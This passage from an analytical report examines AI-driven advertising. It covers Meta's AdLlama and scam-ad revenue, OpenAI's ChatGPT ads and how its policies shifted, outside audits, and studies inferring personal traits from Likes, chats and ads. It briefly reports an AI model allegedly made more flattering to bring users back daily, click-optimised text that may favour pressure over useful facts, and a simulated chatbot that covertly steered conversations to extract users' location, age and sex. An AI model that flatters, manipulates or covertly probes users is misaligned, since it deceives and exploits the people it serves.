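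The test compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, while the number of ads stayed about the same. This gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from for each ad, which could have raised the click rate even if the average text was no more effective. The 6.7% increase is therefore the effect of giving advertisers the tool, and it may come only partly from more persuasive writing.

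### Why a click can't separate information from pressure

Useful information and false claims can both raise an ad's click rate, just as both can raise its predicted action rate in an ad auction. The reward model can't distinguish between them because its training data record which text got more clicks, but not the reason. It would score a false "sale ends tonight" as highly as a helpful fact that drew the same number of clicks.

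Useful information can reduce the number of clicks an ad gets. If a bookshop's ad gives the price of a book, people who can't afford it won't click, which saves them time. If it gives the shop's opening hours, some readers will have everything they need without clicking. But if it promises a "surprising" offer, readers have to click to find out what the offer is. A system trained on clicks may therefore favour text that leaves out the facts most useful to the reader.

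Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for sales, which are what advertisers usually want. They used clicks because sales are too rare to give a clear signal. Training on sales would penalise ads that attract clicks but no buyers, but it would still reward a false deadline if people bought before finding out the truth. To tell the two kinds of influence apart, a study would need to check what readers believed about the product after seeing the ad, or whether buyers were still satisfied a month later. Meta's test measured clicks, showings, ads and variations, so it can't establish whether AdLlama learned to manipulate people. Researchers have studied that question directly in other models.

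### Campaigns that run themselves

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said advertisers would eventually name a business objective and a budget, "and we're gonna do the rest for them", according to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Revenue Popped 22% YoY In Q2*. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to make this possible by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the images, video and text and determine who saw them.

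By 2026 much of this system was in place. Meta's Advantage+ suite chooses an ad's audience and placement and divides the budget. PPC Land put the suite's revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If the two figures cover the same products, Advantage+'s share of Meta's revenue rose only slightly, from about 29% to 31%.

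Meta has also been automating the creative work. Late in 2024 it said more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month. It estimated that businesses using image generation got 7% more conversions.

Google has offered similar automation since 2021 through Performance Max. Advertisers provide a goal, a budget, text and images, and Google's AI assembles ads and places them across Search, YouTube, Gmail and other services. In 2025 Google added AI Max for search campaigns, which can show an ad for searches the advertiser never listed and adapt the headline to the search.

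Automation can weaken human review of ads. In the AdLlama test, an advertiser had to select each variation before anyone saw it and could reject a false claim, though one who profited from the claim might not. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, so that the model could try new formats and learn from people's responses. If advertisers also stopped reviewing the text, a misleading phrase could spread because it increased sales, without anyone having decided to use it.

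### Teenagers' emotions

Internal documents can show what staff said to each other, or to clients, when they didn't expect the public to read it. But the public sees only the documents that someone chose to leak or lawyers chose to use in court, and these may not be typical.

One of the best-known company records is a 23-page Facebook document from 2017, which *The Australian* obtained. Two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared it for advertisers. It described how the company could analyse posts and photos to work out when young people, some as young as 14, felt stressed, anxious or worthless. The worry was that advertisers would use this to reach teenagers at vulnerable moments, for example by showing ads for beauty products to a girl who had just posted that she felt ugly.

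Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never been used to target ads. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review. If Facebook's account is right, the document shows that some staff thought advertisers would find teenagers' moods valuable, but not that the company sold access to them.

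The lack of an option to target "anxious teenagers" is only partly reassuring about newer systems. If people in a low mood buy more of some product, a model that predicts purchases from thousands of recent actions could pick up signs of that mood without labelling it. Neither the 2017 document nor Meta's engineering posts show that this happens.

### Revenue from scam ads

The documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 give more direct evidence about money. Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff also estimated that Meta's services showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

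According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers more to win an ad auction. A higher price should discourage some of them, but Meta also earns more from those who stay. People who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more, because the ad system treated the click as a sign of interest.

According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that this wasn't a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He also said that the 10% estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

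Even if the true share was well below 10%, the documents strongly suggest that Meta weighed lost revenue when deciding how strictly to enforce its rules. They show less about whether Meta builds AI to deceive people, because the scammers wrote the ads, and Meta's systems delivered them and were slow to remove them.

### Targets for time spent

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a 20-year-old woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of increasing time spent on Meta's apps by more than 10%. A later document listed milestones for daily Instagram use per user, which rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026.

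Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach, and that managers used the later milestones to check progress, not as targets. In 2018 Facebook had also changed its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded the woman $6 million in total. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google argued that YouTube was a streaming service, not a social network.

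The emails are good evidence that the head of the company once treated time spent as a goal in itself. They are weaker evidence of manipulation, since better videos also keep people watching. They are also more than ten years old. The 46-minute milestone is more recent, but it matters less if managers tracked it without rewarding staff for reaching it. The woman's lawyers also had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging documents they could find.

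Such cases are also cutting into profit. Meta's operating income fell by 37% in the third quarter of 2026, when it booked its charge over teen mental health. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the pressure on profit to billions of dollars in settlements and to spending on AI.

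## Advertising in chatbots: company statements and outside audits

OpenAI's ad business is less than a year old, and the evidence about it comes mostly from the company's own rules and help pages, plus a handful of outside tests. The business matters because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. Someone who types "kitchen cabinets" into a search engine reveals one interest, but the same person might tell a chatbot that their old cabinets are rotting, that they have $4,000 to spend and that they don't trust their builder.

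### From "last resort" to $1 billion a year

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Harvard that he hated ads and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". According to the AI education firm SmarterX, he called ads "a last resort for us" and argued that they set users' interests against those of the company serving them. He later softened his position, and Search Engine Land quotes him as believing that some ad product could probably be "a net win to the user".

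OpenAI postponed its ad plans in December 2025, when it declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, as PPC Land reported. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads with US adults using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

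OpenAI's ad test began on 9 February. Within six weeks it was reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). At first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000. OpenAI cut the minimum to $50,000 in April and dropped it on 5 May, when it let all US businesses buy ads through a self-service site (PPC Land). On 31 August, OpenAI reported an annualised run rate of $1 billion, tens of thousands of advertisers and ads in more than 40 countries (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

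A run rate scales up a recent period to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. Meta's third-quarter ad revenue, scaled up the same way, was about 250 times OpenAI's. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so its ads earn roughly $1 per weekly user per year, while Meta earns almost $70 per daily user.

OpenAI hopes for more than $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. Even if everyone on Earth used ChatGPT, ad revenue per user would have to rise about twelvefold to reach that target. Some of that increase could come from showing ads to current users who don't see any yet, but most would have to come from more ads per person or a higher price per ad.

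### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

The current conversation matters most in choosing which ad to show. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product would be relevant, but these don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular chat. The system also considers the ad's text, the page it links to, and the user's language and general location.

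If personalisation is on, OpenAI can choose ads using past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories about the user, and which ads the user clicked or hid, as well as the current chat. In the users' version of *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI mentions "select signals" from this wider history but doesn't list them all. Users can switch personalisation off and still see ads based on the current chat. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

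Since May, advertisers have also been able to use custom audiences. They upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches these to ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an advertiser can show ads only to people on the list, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. With a multiplier of 5, a shop that normally bids up to $3 a click would bid up to $15 for past customers.

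For *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox (2026) placed a test ad without using anyone's personal data and concluded that almost anyone could do this in five minutes. He called targeting by contact details normal for the advertising industry but doubted that most users realised it could happen to them. OpenAI requires an uploaded list to match at least 25,000 users for any purpose except exclusion, so an advertiser can't simply upload one person's number and target them. But that minimum applies to the list, so the advertiser can still narrow the audience by location and topic.

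Larger advertisers may soon find it easier to target their customers in ChatGPT. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a reported deal under which LiveRamp, a company that connects businesses' customer data to ad platforms, would help them do so.

### Paying for clicks and sales

OpenAI picks the winning ad in an auction that weighs relevance as well as bids. The winner pays a price that depends on the runner-up, according to the advertisers' version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and can also choose outcome-optimised bidding. By August, most campaigns were priced by the click or optimised for an outcome.

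Charging per click ties OpenAI's income more closely to what users do after seeing an ad. If an advertiser pays $30 per thousand views, OpenAI gets that $30 even if nobody clicks. If the advertiser pays $3 per click instead, then for every thousand views OpenAI gets $30 when 1% lead to a click and $45 when 1.5% do.

OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that with outcome-optimised bidding, the advertiser sets a maximum bid per sale, and the system also uses the predicted chance of a sale to set the bid in each auction. If the maximum is $50 and 6% of people who click are predicted to buy, the system can bid up to $3 a click. If the prediction is 9%, it can bid up to $4.50. At the higher bid and a 1.5% click rate, a thousand views could earn OpenAI up to $67.50, although the actual price depends on rival bids. The advertiser still pays for clicks or views, not for sales.

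Asad Awan, an OpenAI ads executive, told AdExchanger that charging per click would give the company an incentive to improve relevance and targeting. He meant to reassure advertisers, but, as with Meta's ads, extra clicks can come from pressuring users as well as from matching ads to them better.

In a chatbot, the answer as well as the ad can affect whether people click and buy. OpenAI's own model writes the text above an ad in ChatGPT, whereas the post above an ad on Facebook usually comes from a friend or another business. An answer that leaves the user ready to buy would probably raise both the click rate and the sales rate, even if it never mentioned the advertiser. OpenAI has promised to keep ads from influencing answers, which rules out shaping answers this way for advertisers even though doing so could be profitable. The promise becomes more expensive to keep as more advertisers pay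 for results.

OpenAI is also under pressure to make its ads work better. In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) calculates that a ChatGPT ad click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google. One known account paid $1.72 per click. At that price, a shop earning $0.89 per visit would take in about 52 cents for every dollar it spent. OpenAI, however, cites an online shop that took in $3 for every dollar. The $1.72 price and the $3 return each come from a single advertiser, so the typical result could be quite different.

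As on other platforms, ads may also get credit for sales they didn't cause. When advertisers pay by the view, OpenAI can count sales to people who saw an ad but didn't click it. For example, an answer might recommend a brand of boots, with an ad for the same brand below it. If the user buys the boots the next day, the system may credit the ad with a sale that the answer produced.

### The rules that changed

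OpenAI has loosened many of its original limits.

| Subject | Early 2026 | By November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | United States | More than 40 |
| Users | Logged-in adults on Free and Go | Some logged-out users too |
| Placement | Below answers | Also a test during image generation |
| Targeting | Current chat, past chats, reactions to ads | Custom audiences too |
| Reports to advertisers | Total views and clicks | Total conversions too |
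| Health, finance and legal ads | Not allowed | Some allowed from approved US advertisers |

By August, OpenAI had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, approved US advertisers can promote products such as health insurance, dietary supplements, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, credit cards and personal loans. Licensed US lawyers can also advertise. OpenAI still bans ads for debt settlement, diet pills and health products that exploit people's worries about their bodies.

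OpenAI's rule on where ads can appear has changed less visibly. In January the company ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its current policy excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, so ads can still appear in more general conversations about health. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study of commercial prompts, found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Many of these prompts may have been harmless shopping questions, but the result is hard to reconcile with the January wording.

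OpenAI also excludes conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, emotional dependence on ChatGPT or serious financial hardship. This protects users better than a ban on targeting by mood, because it applies even when no advertiser has asked to reach vulnerable users. But it only works if the system detects the problem. Someone who asks which personal loan is quickest may be desperate without saying so, and OpenAI now allows some ads for personal loans.

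Custom audiences are harder to judge. At launch OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and the 25,000-user minimum is arguably one. OpenAI later relaxed the minimum for exclusion lists only, which does little harm to privacy because a small exclusion list doesn't focus ads on anyone (PPC Land). Still, a user who read the February announcement would have expected ads based on their conversations rather than on a phone number they once gave to a shop.

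OpenAI has kept other rules, at least on paper. It still labels ads, keeps them separate from answers, and bans political ads. It does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or to people on Plus, Pro and business plans. It still promises not to sell users' data or optimise for time spent. When DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services, looked into scams on ChatGPT in 2026, ChatGPT had no known scam problem like Meta's, but OpenAI seemed to be approving relatively few advertisers at the time.

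### OpenAI's case

OpenAI mainly argues that ads let people use good AI without paying for it. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and most users don't subscribe. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Free users can refuse ads, but then they get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Those who keep the ads presumably think the extra access is worth it.

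OpenAI can also argue that a chatbot has less need to waste people's time than a social network does. ChatGPT can show a valuable ad after a single question about mortgages, and another hour of chat about something else might bring in little more ad revenue. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and businesses, and it could lose much of that income if ads make people distrust the answers.

OpenAI says that its ads run on different systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't alter or rank answers, and that ChatGPT can't see the ad below its answer unless the user shares it. This separation would prevent the most obvious kind of manipulation, in which the model promotes whichever brand has paid. It would not by itself prevent a subtler kind. If OpenAI tested two versions of its model and released the one that brought in more ad revenue, answers would shift towards selling without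 any advertiser altering them. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers only for helpfulness does rule this out.

As promised, OpenAI doesn't give conversations to advertisers, but its own ad system uses them. Advertisers can also learn a little indirectly. If a company aims an ad at conversations about home renovation, it can guess what the people who click on it were discussing. In a letter released six days after the announcement, Senator Edward Markey objected to using such intimate conversations for targeting in the first place (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

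OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, but it gave no figures (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Stable trust would not show that the ads are harmless, because ads could influence users without their noticing and so leave their trust unchanged.

### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the ads launched, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished, she wrote that ads were not unethical and could pay for wider access. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but worried that the company was building a business with strong incentives to override those rules later.

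Hitzig argues that users told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She thinks ads based on these conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She also points to Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned the votes and made private information public.

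Ten months of ads partly support Hitzig's prediction. OpenAI has widened the targeting, the products and the places where ads appear, and each change makes the ads more useful to advertisers. But the company had said from the start that it would add formats, ways of buying and eligible topics. Its promises on independent answers and time spent, which matter most to Hitzig's argument, are still in place. Her prediction is about what happens when ad revenue is large, and that revenue is still small.

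The promise about time spent also does not cover how often people visit. Hitzig cites reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. If people came back every day because ChatGPT praised them, OpenAI would have more chances to show them ads without trying to lengthen their visits, and would still have kept its promise.

She proposes three ways to limit these incentives while keeping AI widely available:

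- **Cross-subsidies.** Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access. US telecoms companies already contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- **Binding oversight.** A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations the company could use for ads. German law gives workers up to half the seats on some companies' supervisory boards.
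- **Data trusts or cooperatives.** An independent body with a legal duty to users would control their data. At MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative, members decide case by case whether to share theirs with researchers.

Only the surcharge would replace the ad money, but it might push business customers towards rivals that didn't charge it, unless a government applied it to every AI company. Under the other two proposals, OpenAI would still want the ad revenue but could no longer rewrite the rules alone. That fits Hitzig's diagnosis, since she objects less to the current rules than to who can change them.

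### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has promised to keep it free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something.

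OpenAI can reply that its ads don't affect answers. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from answers create an incentive to increase how long people use an assistant and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that companies with ads tend to expand them once revenue targets depend on them. The incentive argument is stronger for return visits than for long conversations, because someone who comes back daily will ask more questions with commercial value, while prolonging one conversation about sleep may not lead to many sales.

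Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with OpenAI and earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, though subscriptions can reward engagement too. Hitzig also points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, so giving up ads costs Anthropic much less. The company acknowledges that its choice has trade-offs, that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and that it might reconsider. It also wants Claude to handle purchases for users, and if it took a commission on those, it would face some of the incentives it now criticises.

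### Meta AI, Google and xAI

Meta can profit from a chatbot without putting ads in the chat. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics, and it initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Users elsewhere could opt out only by not using Meta AI.

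This arrangement keeps ads away from answers more completely than OpenAI's does, but it also hides the connection between them. A person who sees a boot ad two days later has little reason to connect it to the chat. Because each conversation can improve Meta's predictions, the company has an incentive to build a chatbot that people confide in. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) similarly argues that what matters now with chatbots in general is whether prompts shape a system's picture of the user, and what else the company can do with that picture.

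Google has mostly extended its existing search ads to its AI search features. In May 2025, it began showing ads on desktop computers with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and it added eleven countries by December. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), advertisers' existing search, shopping and Performance Max campaigns are eligible, and the usual auction ranks the ads. In some markets, ads appear inside the AI Overview as well as above or below it. SE Ranking found ads on 29.45% of commercial prompts in AI Mode, Google's more conversational search, and 25.94% in ChatGPT.

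In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He said that a user trying to solve a problem would be an ideal person to show a solution to. Paid suggestions would break the separation that OpenAI says it keeps between ads and answers. There is little public evidence of how far xAI has carried out this plan.

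### What outsiders can see

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 fake accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. They held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

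That is about three ads per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's figure. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, a study by the marketing company Evertune, found ads on 72% of answers to prompts that sounded like shopping, such as those with "best deals" or a price limit.

Lurie and her colleagues found that accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. At that rate, if accounts from one neighbourhood saw ads in 4% of conversations, accounts from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher would see them in about 1.5%. The team found no significant link with race, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

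The audit can't explain the income gap in ad exposure. Advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the accounts' conversations might have differed in ways that attracted more ads. Seeing more ads also doesn't mean being more manipulated. But the gap is probably wider among real users than among the fake accounts, because people with less money are also less likely to pay for an ad-free plan.

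The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers and mostly promoted a company instead of a particular product. The separation supports OpenAI's claim about layout, but it is weaker evidence that ads don't influence answers, since a biased answer could appear above a clearly labelled ad. SE Ranking's data are a little more informative about influence. In 96.37% of cases, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source. If paying for ads bought a place in the answer, that number should be lower. But ChatGPT can recommend a brand without citing its website, and the figure doesn't show how often it would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised.

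Outsiders could run a better test by asking the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, or on accounts with and without ads. Large differences would be suspicious, but finding none would be less conclusive, because both kinds of account might use a model that training had already made more commercial. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check for this without access to the training data or fine-tuning process.

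Personalisation is even harder to study from outside. Researchers can give a fake account an income and some invented conversations, but not years of real confessions, which are Hitzig's main worry. They also lack access to the losing bids, the predicted chance of a sale and the past chats that helped select an ad, all of which OpenAI can see. OpenAI could also withhold ads from a random group of users for a year and publish how their answers, return visits and purchases compared with everyone else's.

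## Measurement studies: inferring traits and sorting people into groups

Outsiders can't see what Meta or OpenAI predicts about a particular person, but they can test how much the same kinds of data reveal. Researchers usually ask volunteers for their data and for facts about themselves, hide those facts from a model, and check how well it predicts them. The model is performing trait inference, which means estimating a characteristic, such as personality, income or politics, from data that don't state it. Advertisers can use trait inference for segmentation, dividing a population into groups that get different messages or prices.

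### From Likes to personality

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and posts they had clicked to approve. The team built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked something. Almost all the other cells held zeros. A standard technique, singular-value decomposition, then condensed each row into 100 scores, so that people with similar tastes had similar scores. Finally, regression found how much weight to put on each score:

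**predicted age = constant + weight₁ × score₁ + … + weight₁₀₀ × score₁₀₀**

The team always tested the weights on people it hadn't used to calculate them.

Some of the most predictive Likes had no obvious link to the trait they predicted. Liking "Curly Fries", for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker hints from Likes of popular pages, such as Britney Spears's. People therefore can't keep a trait private just by avoiding the pages that name it.

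Researchers usually score predictions of traits measured on a scale by the correlation (*r*) between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to new experiences and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a similar model's judgements with those of volunteers' Facebook friends. The model's judgements correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire results, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend and 300 to beat a spouse.

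Suppose an advertiser wants to split people into the more and less extraverted halves of the population. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.56 puts about 69% of people in the correct half and 0.49 puts about 66% there, compared with 50% by chance. The friends were at a disadvantage because they filled in a 10-item questionnaire, while the volunteers had answered 100 items (*Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends*, 2015).

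Other studies typically found weaker results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which put the average correlations for five personality traits between 0.29 and 0.40. That is enough to sort about 59% to 63% of people correctly. Income, which is more obviously useful to advertisers, is about as predictable. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of up to 0.43 for 2,623 Americans.

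### Wrong about most people and still profitable

For traits with two values, Kosinski and colleagues reported a different accuracy measure, which is easy to misread. Their model distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", meaning that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. But an ad platform has to classify people one at a time, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, going by their profiles. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the platform could choose a cutoff score that correctly classifies about 80% of each group. Among 1,000 men, that cutoff would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only 15% of the men flagged would be gay.

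Rare traits always cause this problem, but it matters less to advertisers than one might think. Suppose 10% of people have some trait, and a test is right 80% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Each ad costs one cent to show. Of the people with the trait, 1% buy the product, and each sale earns the advertiser $5 before ad costs. Nobody else buys it.

| | Show the ad to everyone | Show it to the flagged group |
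| --- | --- | --- |
| People who see it | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Those with the trait | 10,000 (10%) | 8,000 (31%) |
| Sales | 100 | 80 |
| Earnings before ad costs | $500 | $400 |
| Cost of ads | $1,000 | $260 |
| Profit or loss | −$500 | +$140 |

The test is wrong for 69% of the people it flags, but using it still turns the advertiser's loss into a profit. Each mistake costs the advertiser a cent, and the flagged group only needs to contain a higher share of likely buyers than the population does.

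The people in the table can lose much more than a cent. Kosinski and colleagues mention a US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. They warn that vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal a pregnancy to a woman's family, or wrongly suggest one, with tragic results in some cultures. The test's errors also do little to protect the people it identifies correctly. If the trait were a gambling problem, a casino that targeted everyone flagged would still reach 8,000 people with the problem, along with the 18,000 flagged by mistake.

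The data can only be so inaccurate, at least if advertisers check their results. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites earlier research in which the demographic labels that data brokers sell were less accurate than a coin flip. Labels that inaccurate would not have made the campaign in the table succeed.

### Language models and what people write

A language model needs only a prompt to infer someone's traits, whereas the Facebook models had to learn from thousands of people whose traits were known. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

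Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits they checked, including 98% for sex, 86% for location and 62.5% for income. When they ran the comments through commercial software that removes place names and other identifying details, accuracy on location fell only to about 55%.

The headline figure probably overstates how much GPT-4 could learn about a typical user. The team chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. It also had no answers from the users, so team members read each profile, labeled the person's traits, and kept only the labels they felt quite certain of. The figure therefore measures how well GPT-4 matched what a careful human reader could already work out. GPT-4 did this 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost, which matters more to a company with a billion users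 than to an individual prying into someone's life.

Larger models did better in that test. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models also generally did better within families of related models, but the pattern was less reliable across families, where some small models beat bigger ones.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better answers to check inferences against and used data closer to what a chatbot company holds. They collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age and country. They removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model well behind today's best, to infer age, gender and country from the rest.

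The model guessed gender correctly for about 76% of users. Always guessing "male" would have been right for 66%, the share of volunteers who were men. The model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, largely because it treated questions about software or finance as a sign of a male user. It also placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis with fluent English in the United States or Britain, and it correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertiser using these guesses would reach young men fairly well but would often show women ads meant for men.

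For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella compared chats with Google searches and YouTube histories. Chats best predicted age, education and voting preference, Google searches best predicted gender and income, and YouTube searches best predicted religion. For these traits, a ChatGPT history seems about as revealing as the records Google has held for years. But chatbot companies often don't need to infer personal information, because users type it in themselves. Before filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained such information.

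A chatbot can also ask people questions to assess their personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, asking, for example, whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model scored the transcripts, and its scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a standard questionnaire. Peters and Matz got correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 when they gave GPT models people's Facebook posts. Because the chatbot study had only 33 participants, its true correlations could be much lower or higher.

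Those volunteers knew the purpose of the questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that steered friendly conversations to learn where users lived, their age and their sex, while hiding that purpose. Its guesses were right 59% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal this information. But GPT-4 generated both sides of the conversation, so this is weak evidence about how real people would respond.

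### Reading people from the ads they see

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, asked what the ads a person sees reveal about that person. They collected 435,314 ads that 891 Australian Facebook users saw and recorded with a browser plugin between 2021 and 2023. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe each ad, summarise what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combine the summaries into a profile.

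Chen and colleagues report that the AI clearly beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer in Australia. This baseline was easy to beat because the volunteers were unusual Australians. On party preference, it always answered the Liberal–National Coalition and was right only 3% of the time, because hardly any of the volunteers supported the Coalition. A fairer baseline would always give the most common answer among the volunteers, which can be calculated from their published demographics.

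| Trait | AI's accuracy | Always giving the volunteers' most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 76% | 64% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 21% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Party preference | 42% | 37% |
| Education | 44% | 42% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 16% |

The ads revealed a fair amount about age and gender, a little about work and politics, and almost nothing about exact income. The AI did slightly better than the table suggests, because always guessing the most common answer never identifies anyone in a smaller group, and the AI's wrong guesses about age were usually close.

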